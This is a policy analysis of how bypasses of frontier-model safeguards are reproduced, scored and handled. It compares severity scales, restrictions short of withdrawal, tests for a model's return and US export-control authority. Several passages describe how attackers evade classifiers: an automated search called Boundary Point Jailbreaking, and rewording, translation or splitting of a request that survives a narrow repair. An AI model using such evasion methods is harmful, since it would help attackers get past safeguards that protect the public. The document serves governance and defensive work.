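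For biology, whether a bypass triggers withdrawal depends heavily on which stage of the work the trigger measures. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that leading models score about 52% on a virology test on which experts score about 22%. It finds large uplift in information, substantial uplift in design, and low and uncertain uplift in carrying out the whole process. Almost any bypass of a leading model's biology safeguards would therefore meet a trigger that required only expert-level information, but perhaps none would meet one that required proof that novices could complete a weapon. The paper adds that a model may perform worse when it recognises a trial, so a low result is not entirely reassuring.

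A biological trigger should therefore apply before anyone has demonstrated the whole process, for instance when a bypass gives non-experts material help, unavailable elsewhere, with a difficult step. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) supports this kind of caution by recommending safety margins wide enough to allow for uncertain estimates, and "good, not perfect" thresholds rather than waiting for complete data.

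The time available to respond also differs between biological and cyber misuse. A novice trying to make a biological weapon would probably need weeks or months, which gives the developer time to repair a bypass before suspending the model. A cyberattack can begin the same afternoon, so a cyber deadline may have to be hours or days. However, a software company can repair the flaw that an attack exploits, which makes the model's answer useless against updated systems, while instructions for making a pathogen remain useful for much longer.

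The companies have not settled on a threshold for cyber risk. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk in its safety framework, but the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that thresholds can be hard to set and evaluate. The combined trigger could work for both biological and cyber risks, provided that the biological version can be met by weaker evidence of uplift and the cyber version allows less time for a fix.

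## How a reported bypass is checked and scored

Whichever trigger a regulator adopts, someone first has to find out what a reported bypass does. In June 2026 officials spent about a day on this and had no agreed procedure. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent one. The two agencies would receive each report, reproduce the attack and its variants, test it on models from across the industry and assess its severity. They would share the results within the government and authorise publication in whatever way carried the least risk. CNAS also suggests monthly meetings with developers, so that officials know whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. The government would still have to decide what to do about the model, but it could base that decision on test results.

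### Intake and reproduction

Software companies usually run bug bounties to receive reports from testers, but El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026) notes that ChatGPT's bounty did not yet cover bypasses. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic launched a programme for it on HackerOne, a site where companies receive such reports. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that developers cannot find and fix weaknesses at scale without effective channels for outside researchers.

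Reproducing a bypass takes more attempts than reproducing most software faults, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a bypass works 20% of the time, a tester who tries it five times has a 33% chance of seeing only refusals. It takes 14 attempts to bring that chance below 5%. The tester also needs to know which version of the safeguards the reporter faced, since the developer may have changed a classifier since. It is also important to test variants of the prompt, because a fix that blocks only the original wording is of little use.

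The tester then has to check whether the answers are correct. A list of 50 supposed software flaws, of which three are real, is much less useful to an attacker than a list of just those three, because picking them out takes expertise. Anthropic lowers a bypass's score for this reason in its draft severity scale.

### Testing other models

Investigators need to run the same task on other models to learn whether an attacker could have got the answer elsewhere, as Anthropic did with Amazon's examples in June. They also need to run the same attack on other models to learn how many products share the weakness, which is what CNAS asks for. If the attack works on four companies' models, fixing one of them will not protect anyone for long.

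A weakness in one model is not always present in others. The research organisation FAR.AI ran identical attacks on four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It found hundreds of reliable bypasses in the two weakest models and none in the two strongest.

Researchers can also measure uplift by giving some participants the bypassed model and comparing their work with that of participants without it. An earlier Anthropic report on its ASL-3 standard, a set of stricter safeguards, includes preliminary results from an uplift trial that used a recently discovered bypass. Such a trial gives better evidence about novices than a comparison between models does, but it would probably take too long if the decision to suspend a model must be made within a week.

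### CNAS's four axes

CNAS would have the agencies judge each bypass on four axes:

- Universality: whether it works for a single prompt, for many prompts in one domain, or for many across several domains.
- Depth: whether it works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation, or in a long task that the model carries out by itself.
- Unlocks: how dangerous the resulting content is, from mild or already available to severe harm that would otherwise be out of reach.
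- Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce it. The steps run from one sophisticated team, through less capable groups that share methods, to a published technique and finally a published prompt.

CNAS gives no formula for combining these judgements. An official can therefore quickly see that a bypass is narrow but dangerous, though two officials could draw opposite conclusions from the same profile.

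### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Under Anthropic's draft, reviewers score a bypass on four axes and add up the results to get a single level, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

*Capability gain* is another name for uplift. Its top score, 4, is for expert-level help that would have severe consequences if someone misused it. *Breadth* is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works for, and a technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.

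*Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. The skill meant here is with language models, not the hacking skill considered under capability gain, so a bypass may require an expert prompter and still give that person hacking abilities they lacked. *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

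If the capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the bypass is rated CJS-0, whatever it would have scored on the other axes. This rule is necessary partly because adding scores cannot account for a bypass that gives attackers nothing at all. Suppose each extra point on an axis made a bypass three times as serious. A bypass with 2 points for gain and 1 for breadth would then be 3² × 3, or 27, times as serious as one with no points. A 0 for gain would only multiply the seriousness by one, not reduce it to zero.

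*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes Anthropic's examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4. A harmless example of SQL injection, an attack on databases, is CJS-0 because common tutorials already contain it.

Reviewers can raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three reasons for raising it: a single output is very dangerous, the developer has no quick way to block the bypass, or the bypass becomes materially worse when combined with other unfixed ones. This rule makes it harder for a developer to argue for a lower rating after seeing the result, although the developer can still score the axes leniently.

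### Log4Shell

A bypass's rating depends on the date because uplift does. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a bypass that gets a model to find the flaw is rated more severe in December 2021 than today. Today its capability gain is 0, so it is rated CJS-0 even if the prompt is public and anyone can use it.

This does not conflict with the rule against lowering a score, because that rule applies only within one assessment. A later assessment starts from the tools available then. But if nobody reassesses old findings, their levels will gradually become too high.

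Well-known flaws are also poor test material. A current model's training data probably included descriptions of Log4Shell, so the model's success with that flaw is weak evidence that it could find one nobody has described. To learn what else a bypass lets the model do, testers need flaws that are new to it.

### One finding on both schemes

Finding B in the comparison of triggers was a bypass known to members of a small hacking forum. It produced one working attack on water-pump software, and no other model or tool could produce that attack. Suppose also that the members only need to paste in one prompt and that the attack runs without changes.

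| Question | CNAS | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| How much dangerous help does it give beyond other tools? | Unlocks: highest step | Capability gain: 4 |
| How many requests does it work for? | Universality: lowest step | Breadth: 0 |
| How long a task can the model carry out? | Depth: lowest step | No separate axis |
| How much skill does the attacker need? | No separate axis | Ease of weaponization: high |
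| Who can get the technique? | Diffusion: second of four steps | Discoverability: intermediate |
| Result | A profile with no total | One level, which reviewers may raise |

Under both schemes, the bypass is narrow and dangerous, but they differ on what makes it urgent. The attack looks limited on CNAS's axes because it needs only a single exchange. Anthropic's reviewers would find this concerning because the attack takes so little effort. Anthropic's breadth axis also covers only cyber tasks, so a technique that bypassed safeguards on biology tasks as well would score no higher.

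Adding the scores can produce an odd ranking. If every axis ran from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, the pump bypass might score 4 + 0 + 4 + 2 = 10. A public prompt that gave novices slight help with many kinds of attack might score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. Reviewers could raise the pump bypass above its calculated level but could not lower the public prompt below its own.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

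The Frontier Model Forum later released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework for use across the industry. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, it strongly resembles Anthropic's draft. The framework scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four axes. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

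Capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, which should keep the public prompt above from outranking the pump bypass. The definitions at the extremes are also more concrete:

| Axis | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | Attacks about as capable as those of the model without safeguards |
| Scope | One action or target | At least two unrelated categories of cyberattack, without redesigning the technique |
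| Ease of deployment | Experts must steer the model | A novice can get an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Requires heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look up the technique |

The Forum says a bypass that scores 0 can still be harmful, but the developer should handle it through ordinary policies and security ratings. Tom's Hardware gives the example of using a model to flood a website with traffic. Attackers can already buy that service on the black market, so the bypass scores 0 unless the model does it better.

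### What software ratings can teach

The industry already has a common scale for software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0.0 to 10.0. CloudSEK's *What is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)?* (2026) reports that Log4Shell received the maximum score. A bypass that gets a model to find Log4Shell today is rated only CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale. The two ratings can both be right, because CVSS rates how dangerous the flaw is, while Anthropic's scale rates how much the model helps someone find it.

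Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* supports the comparison but warns that organisations used CVSS badly for years. Much of the US government set repair deadlines mainly by the basic severity score, which does not show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected system. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced those mandates with a decision framework that accounts for such circumstances. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that attackers will use a given flaw in the next 30 days.

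Bypasses have no comparable forecast. Building one would require records of real misuse, and for hosted models most of those records are in the developers' logs. Resilient Cyber points out that the same bypass is far more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. The four axes mostly describe the technique, so a regulator would have to consider separately what the model can access. This is one reason not to base a withdrawal on the CJS level alone.

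An older bypass score shows how much depends on the choice of axes. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out a formula used for AI bug reports:

Score = 10 × (0.25 BV + 0.15 BM + 0.3 RT + 0.3 FD)

BV and BM are the shares of tested vendors and models that the technique affects, RT is the share of subjects a tester can adapt it to, and FD is the fidelity of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a technique scores 6.95 if it affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, adapts to two of three subjects and has 80% fidelity. If the pump bypass affected one of five vendors and one of ten models, it would score only 3.65 even with perfect fidelity. The formula has no term for uplift, so the score depends largely on how widely a technique works and little on what an attacker could do with the answer.

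### Objections to the severity scale

One complaint is that a company should not write the scale for judging its own products. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* describes Anthropic as "not-so-quietly bidding to author a rulebook" for the industry. Resilient Cyber would prefer that an independent body do the work, such as OWASP, a software-security organisation that is developing a broader score for AI vulnerabilities. The Resilient Cyber writer discloses being a founding member of that OWASP project. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also have representatives among the project's founders, so moving the scale there would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it. The Frontier Model Forum is less independent still, since its members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kumari's *Explained*.

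The complaint applies most strongly to the rule that scoring ends when capability gain is zero. Anthropic defended itself in June by arguing that other models could do what Fable 5 had done, which would put Amazon's finding at or near the bottom of Anthropic's own scale. Officials were worried about what else the technique might unlock. The breadth axis should capture this, but reviewers never reach it if they find no gain on the reported examples. They should therefore try the technique on harder tasks before giving a bypass 0 for capability gain.

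Testers can usually get the rival models they need to measure uplift, because the baseline includes only what attackers can get, which excludes unreleased models. Deciding how much effort to put into testing those models is harder. A developer defending its product has reason to keep rewording a task until some other model succeeds, while a tester hostile to the developer may give up after one attempt. Fixing the number of attempts in advance and giving every model the same tools would help.

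The scores also depend on judgement, since reviewers can disagree about what counts as expert-level work. Anthropic concedes that any scoring method will be imperfect. CVSS also relies on judgement. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) says the system's designers sorted 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 sets, asked experts to compare the sets, and ranked them from least to most severe. Experts also helped choose the boundaries between severity levels. AI developers could collect similar comparisons for bypasses, but they would need many more worked cases than Anthropic has published.

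### How the threat of withdrawal changes reporting

People may report differently once they know that a report can take a product off the market. A researcher looking for recognition has more reason to describe a narrow bypass as universal, or to call an official before the developer has had a chance to look. A researcher can also earn more by splitting one broad technique into several narrow ones if the bounty pays a fixed sum per report, or by exaggerating if it pays by severity.

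Customers have the opposite incentive. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a company would lose $100,000 for each day without the model, and that a report had a 5% chance of causing a 19-day suspension, as long as Fable 5's. The expected cost to the company would be $95,000. A $10,000 bounty would not make up for that, and its engineers might avoid the prompt instead of reporting it. The customers who use a model most are also the most likely to come across its weaknesses. They would be more willing to report them if most reports led to repairs while the service kept running.

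Competitors have the expertise to find bypasses and a commercial reason to publicise them. Their reports can still be accurate, and trying to reproduce the bypasses will expose false reports, but it will not correct for selective testing. If every company attacks only the market leader, the leader will appear to have the weakest safeguards. CNAS's proposal to test each attack across the industry would discourage this somewhat, because a company that reported a rival would expose its own models to the same attack. Given the spread that FAR.AI found, a company with weak safeguards would take a considerable risk by reporting a rival.

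### Confidentiality and independent checks

A published technique scores higher on Anthropic's discoverability axis than a confidential one, so the reporter has some control over the rating. Scoring this way is sensible, since fewer attackers can use a secret technique. But it also gives developers a reason to pay researchers to stay silent, and it lets a researcher or rival push the rating up by threatening to publish. A regulator could reduce both problems by asking for two ratings, one for the bypass as it stands and one for after it becomes public.

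Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the claims, as it did in June. An independent laboratory could have tested Amazon's technique in confidence and published its scores, the number of attempts and the comparison models without revealing the prompt. It could also have tried the technique on harder tasks, which might have settled the main technical dispute.

CAISI has the expertise for this work, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. A second laboratory, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, could score the same bypass without seeing CAISI's result. A one-level difference between the scores would show officials roughly how precise the scale was, while a three-level difference would mean re-examining the evidence. The extra check might take days, so officials would need a provisional score first for a fast-moving cyber threat.

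The technique can become public later, so that other researchers can learn from it and test the repair. When a bypass affects several companies' models, publication should wait until every company has had a chance to block it, because a prompt that no longer works on the first model may still work on the others.

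## Responses short of withdrawal, and conditions for return

Once testers have confirmed what a bypass does, a developer can often deal with it while most people keep using the model. CNAS names four responses of increasing severity: patching the bypass, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to people with verified identities, and cutting off the public. There are several others, which differ in how much they disrupt users and what they leave open to attackers.

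### Deployment corrections

In September 2023, O'Brien and colleagues set out an early and detailed version of this ladder, which they called "deployment corrections". Most work on dangerous models at the time dealt with tests before release, but O'Brien and colleagues argued that such tests would miss some dangers, partly because people keep finding ways to make a released model more capable. They borrowed their procedure from cybersecurity teams, which prepare for incidents, watch for them, respond, and then restore service.

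Some proposed restrictions don't depend on recognising a dangerous request. A developer can cap the number of prompts per hour, limit how much text the model can process at once, or stop it from browsing the web and running other software. The proposed forms of shutdown range from taking the model off the market to destroying it, and include a moratorium that lasts until independent reviewers approve the model's return.

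Two hypothetical cases illustrate the choice between restricting a model and withdrawing it. In the first, a company raises its limit on prompts per hour, and people use the model to run a campaign against a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers. It lifts the limit months later, after identifying the culprits and adding more tracking. In the second, attackers use a competitor's leaked model to write prompts that get past a company's filters faster than it can patch them. The company considers keeping the service open for approved customers but fears that attackers will hack into their accounts, so it withdraws the model completely. The responses differ largely because the second company can't keep up with the attackers.

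O'Brien and colleagues also warned that companies would become less willing to withdraw a model once other products depended on it. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta shut down its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers relied on either. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeated the proposal and stressed that developers need continuous monitoring and thresholds for acting.

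### The ladder of responses

Except for the first row, which uses a 2025 estimate by Anthropic, the speeds in this table are rough guesses.

| Response | What changes | Speed | Who bears the burden | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain or add a classifier | The service blocks the reported technique | Often 1–10 days | People with similar but harmless requests | Variants and unrelated techniques |
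| Widen the safety margin | The classifier blocks more doubtful requests | Hours, if it needs no retraining | Many legitimate users in that field | Requests that look clearly harmless |
| Send flagged requests to a weaker model | The user gets a weaker answer instead of none | Immediate, if the developer has prepared it | People who need the stronger model | Whatever the classifier fails to flag |
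| Switch off one capability | The service drops a subject or a tool | Hours to days | Everyone who uses that capability | Other capabilities and disguised requests |
| Ban accounts | Particular people lose access | Minutes, once the developer identifies them | A few users, some of them innocent | New accounts and unnoticed attackers |
| Require verified identity | Anonymous use ends | Weeks, unless the system exists | People who cannot or will not identify themselves | Stolen accounts and attackers with clean records |
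| Restrict to vetted users | Only approved users keep access | Hours with a ready list, otherwise weeks | Everyone else | Stolen credentials and dishonest insiders |
| Suspend | Nobody has access for a time | Hours | All users | Other models and any stolen copies |
| Retire for good | Access ends permanently | Hours | All users | Other models and any stolen copies |

A developer can combine these responses. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model instead of blocking them adds no protection, but it makes a classifier with a wide safety margin easier for users to tolerate.

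Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a model released with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and it chose to block these questions rather than delay the release by weeks or months. In August, after several weeks of work, it introduced a more precise classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model, Opus 5, by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unusable for professional biology research.

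This "switch" was itself a classifier, which someone might bypass. Removing a tool is a firmer restriction, because no prompt can make a service run code if the developer has disconnected the software that runs it. But an attacker can still copy the code the model writes and run it elsewhere.

Users also need to know when a restriction affects them. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic apologised for hiding Fable 5's safeguards against using it to develop leading language models, and made them visible. Hiding a safeguard gives attackers less information about what triggers it, but an honest user may mistake a weakened answer for the model's best work.

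Banning accounts affects few people, but the developer has to identify the attackers first. Anthropic (2026) reports that it disrupted malicious operations in seven areas between December 2025 and August 2026, and that all but one involved models weaker than Fable or Mythos. Strong safeguards may have kept attackers away from Fable 5, but the model was available for less than a third of that period, and Anthropic could count only the misuse it detected.

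The developer has to build an identity system before an emergency. Anthropic had no reliable nationality check ready when the June order arrived. O'Brien and colleagues point out that it is also harder to check the identity of people who reach a model through another company's app.

Vetting goes further than identity checks. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, describes checking an organisation's legitimacy, information security and compliance with Anthropic's policies. Approved users can work without the usual classifiers. Anthropic says it expects to block high-risk cybersecurity work on Fable 5 until it has better controls to limit such work to "known good actors". Such controls would spare many defenders the effects of a repair, though anyone who stole one of their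 accounts would have the same access.

### What Anthropic promises when safeguards fail

Anthropic's promises to stop deployment have weakened since 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed in the first version of its safety policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, Anthropic still promised to restrict deployment if it could not show that its safeguards met the required standard. That standard included fixing bypasses quickly enough to keep them from meaningfully helping anyone cause a catastrophe.

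Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Under version 3.4 (2026), it promises to delay deployment when it has a clear lead over its competitors, and when all of them have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Both promises apply only to models that can replace its researchers or dramatically accelerate AI progress. In other cases, Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing". The policy's table of dangerous capabilities does not include cyberattacks, so a bypass like Amazon's would not require the company to withdraw a model. Version 3.4 took effect a week after Fable 5 returned, and none of its five listed changes deals with bypasses.

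Anthropic's reason for the rewrite is that if careful developers pause while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace. This is a serious argument against a long pause in development, but it is less persuasive against suspending one model for two weeks, because the company could continue its research in the meantime.

In the 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic makes a more specific promise to investigate and take "appropriate corrective action within 30 days" if a change, such as the spread of effective universal bypasses, could seriously weaken the case for the safeguards. The report lists possible actions, including stronger classifiers and larger bounties but not suspension, and calls them examples rather than commitments.

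Anthropic also expected a highly effective, publicly known universal bypass to be available no more than 10 to 20% of the time, and considered its safeguards adequate even at that rate. It reasoned that short gaps in protection would be of limited use to someone making such a weapon, because the work is slow. This reasoning does not apply to cyberattacks.

### How fast repairs are

The same 2025 report gives the most detailed published repair times. Anthropic says it needs 30 to 40 minutes to create a new classifier and one or two hours to evaluate it, but deploying it can take days. Ordinary repairs often take one to ten days in total. An attack that exposes a fundamental weakness may require a new kind of defence, which takes weeks to months. In 2024, Anthropic planned to adjust the model's prompting to reinforce its safety rules until a patch was ready.

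In June 2026, 18 days passed between the government's order and the lifting of the controls. Repairs usually take less time, but the published dates do not show how much of this period Anthropic spent on technical work and how much on negotiations with officials.

The fast repairs depend on automation. A language model writes many variations on a reported bypass, and the developer trains the classifier on them. Anthropic tested this method on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked an earlier system. It divided the prompts by date, trained a classifier on variations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. But the share of harmless advanced biology questions that were blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

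This is encouraging evidence that a repair can also stop attacks it was not trained on. But both halves came from the same testing programme, so the later attacks may have resembled the earlier ones more than a new attacker's would. Even at the lower success rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have a 41% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Why variants can survive a repair

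Suppose a classifier learns to block a request for attack code presented as a debugging exercise. The attacker could translate the request, present it as a code review, or split it into five questions that each look harmless. A developer that retests only the original prompt will see a refusal every time and learn nothing about these alternatives. Anthropic's 99% figure for its June classifier has this limitation.

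Attackers can also automate the search for a variant. CNAS describes one technique for this, the British AI Security Institute's Boundary Point Jailbreaking. The attacker starts with harmful prompts that the model refuses and distorts their text at random until some get through. The attacker then changes the attack text added to the prompts to increase the share that gets through, while gradually removing the distortion, until the undistorted prompts get through too.

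After the developer repairs a classifier, the attacker can run the same search against the new version. The search will probably trigger many refusals, so monitoring might expose the attacker before it succeeds. A test that only replays saved prompts does not measure the attacker's ability to adapt or the developer's ability to detect a new search.

### What a return should require

A regulator deciding whether to end a suspension should ask whether the reason for it still applies, because nobody can show that a model has no remaining bypass. Usually the developer will have to repair the safeguards, but the reason can also cease to apply in other ways. If the bypassed model can attack one kind of water-pump software, for example, the suspension could end once the water companies have updated their pumps. It could also end if an open-weight model came to offer the same help, since the suspension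 would no longer keep that help from attackers.

If the return depends on a repair, the first requirement should be a test on new variants of the bypass, written by people who did not build the repair. If 300 randomly chosen variants all fail, testers can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such variants would work. To lower that limit to 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 variants, all of which fail. These figures apply only to variants similar to those tested, so a skilled team should also spend a fixed number of hours adapting its attack to the repaired model. The team should include tasks that weaker models cannot do, because a repair that blocks the bypass on easy tasks may not block it on dangerous ones.

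In O'Brien and colleagues' second hypothetical case, the company tests its own repair and "may" ask outsiders to certify the results. For a model that a regulator has suspended, outside testing should be compulsory. The developer wants its product back on sale, and the officials who ordered the suspension may want to justify it, so the testers should be independent of both.

Testers also have to check the service that customers will actually use, because even a good classifier doesn't protect a route where it is switched off. Over eleven months, Anthropic processed 133 million exchanges with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Testers should use every app, programming interface and cloud partner to send requests that the safeguards ought to block, and repeat these tests regularly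 after the model returns.

After access returns, the developer should monitor the model more closely than usual, and there should be an agreed finding that would close access again, such as a variant of the bypass that restores the dangerous help. Access can also return in stages, starting with vetted users, as it did with Mythos 5. Each stage gives the developer evidence about false alarms and misuse before the next group gains access.

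The approval should expire, perhaps after six months, because attacks improve even if the model stays the same. The developer would then have to repeat the tests to keep the model on sale. Any extra restrictions should have an expiry date too. Otherwise, broad restrictions that the developer adopted in an emergency could become permanent because nobody had to justify them again.

### Should there be a fixed deadline?

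Anthropic already sets deadlines for other software makers to deal with flaws that Claude finds. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives them 90 days by default, with a possible 14-day extension. For critical flaws that attackers are already using, the target is seven days, with a possible extension of another seven.

With a similar deadline for bypasses, developers, officials and customers would know what to expect. It would also prevent a developer from leaving a dangerous bypass open while it works on something more profitable. But repairs take anywhere from a day to several months, so a single deadline would not suit them all. A developer given ten days to fix a fundamental weakness will probably block the model from answering questions on a whole subject, which may be right for a dangerous bypass but excessive for a minor one.

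The penalty for missing the deadline would also have to change, from publishing the flaw to imposing the next suitable restriction on the ladder, such as switching off one capability or limiting it to vetted users. Software users can respond to a published flaw by installing a repair or disconnecting the affected system, but users of a hosted model can do nothing about a published, unrepaired bypass, and attackers gain a working method.

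A deadline on the suspension itself would make officials justify keeping the model offline. For example, a suspension could lapse after 14 days unless the regulator renewed it and published at least a summary of its tests. Under that rule, the order against Fable 5 would have come up for renewal on 26 June, and officials would have had to explain what was still wrong with the model.

If a suspension has a deadline, attackers could wait for it to pass, or a dangerous model could return because the testers were slow. The regulator can prevent most of this by renewing the suspension if the evidence supports keeping the model offline. Officials might renew every suspension out of habit, so each renewal should require new test results and a list of what the developer still has to fix.

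## Who can order a withdrawal in the United States

Rules about how long a suspension may last are useful only if somebody has the legal power to order one. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported in July that Congress had not agreed on a federal framework for AI, which left the models subject to state laws and general-purpose statutes. This was still true at the start of December. Without a federal framework, Commerce Secretary Lutnick based the June order on export-control law, which Congress wrote to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from the wrong foreign recipients.

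### The "is informed" letter

In June, Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, uses such letters to tell a single company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence to export something. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has fairly regularly used them to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, a scope that Just Security calls unprecedented.

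The law firm Mayer Brown sets out Lutnick's two legal grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), part of the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

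The second ground concerns particular countries, so it is hard to see how it justifies a licence requirement for a programmer in Canada. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the government some factual basis for concern, but finds no precedent for using this ground worldwide.

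The first ground is broader, but the statute requires an interagency and public-notice process for emerging technologies. House members Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu asked Lutnick in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether he had followed that process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it.

Under Secretary Kessler testified in July that no interagency review was required, but this answered only part of the question. According to S&P Global, he was contrasting "is informed" letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. That contrast does not explain why the Commerce Department could skip the separate process for emerging technologies.

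The members asked Lutnick 12 questions. They wanted to know whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had tested every model to the same standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem, what would end the restriction, and who would decide. At Kessler's hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies.

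### Whether remote use of a model is an export

The order also depended on treating access to a model as an export, as sending controlled blueprints to a factory abroad clearly is. It applied to foreigners inside the United States because releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the country counts as a "deemed export."

Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with model weights probably do receive technology in this sense, as the Harvard Law Review concedes. A customer sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or source code.

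BIS's earlier positions make it hard to call that exchange an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls when no technology or source code is transferred. In a 2016 rule, it explained that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Mayer Brown also points to the pending Remote Access Security Act, which would authorise BIS to regulate remote access, and infers that Congress believes BIS lacks this power now. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes write bills to confirm powers an agency already claims.

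The government's best answer is probably the risk of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this by sending its models huge numbers of questions. Harvard Law Review replies that engineers can also, with great effort, reconstruct source code from object code (the version of a program that a computer runs), yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. Even if the distillation argument succeeds, it supports limits on mass querying much better than a ban on a single foreigner's question.

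Under another theory, which the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein suggested and the Harvard Law Review discusses, an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item. This theory would suit a bypass better, because the danger lies in particular answers, such as working attack code. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves and named no controlled items that their answers would help someone make.

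Sanctions law is not an easy alternative. The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but Congress has barred the use of sanctions law to restrict "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could instead publish a control for models above stated technical limits, using a category reserved for new technologies. Developers would then know in advance which capabilities worried the government.

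On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may have little reason to rule on them. Without a ruling, the next developer to receive such a letter might have a strong legal case but still have to keep its model offline while a court considered it.

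### The terms of the proposals

Two of the four members who questioned Lutnick later wrote bills. Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, on 23 July. Obernolte, a Republican, wrote the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In October, Politico obtained a third proposal, the draft AEGIS Act, which Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices.

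The table draws on the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* and *FRONTIER Act* (both 2026) and, for Anthropic's draft, on BusinessToday's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An incident outside testing, such as loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | A "present or impending" risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | A foreseeable and imminent danger of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act |
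| Decision-maker | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| Proof | The Secretary's determination, with no stated standard | A preliminary determination, then a written finding of fact | An independent evaluator's assessment, with the legal standard not reported |
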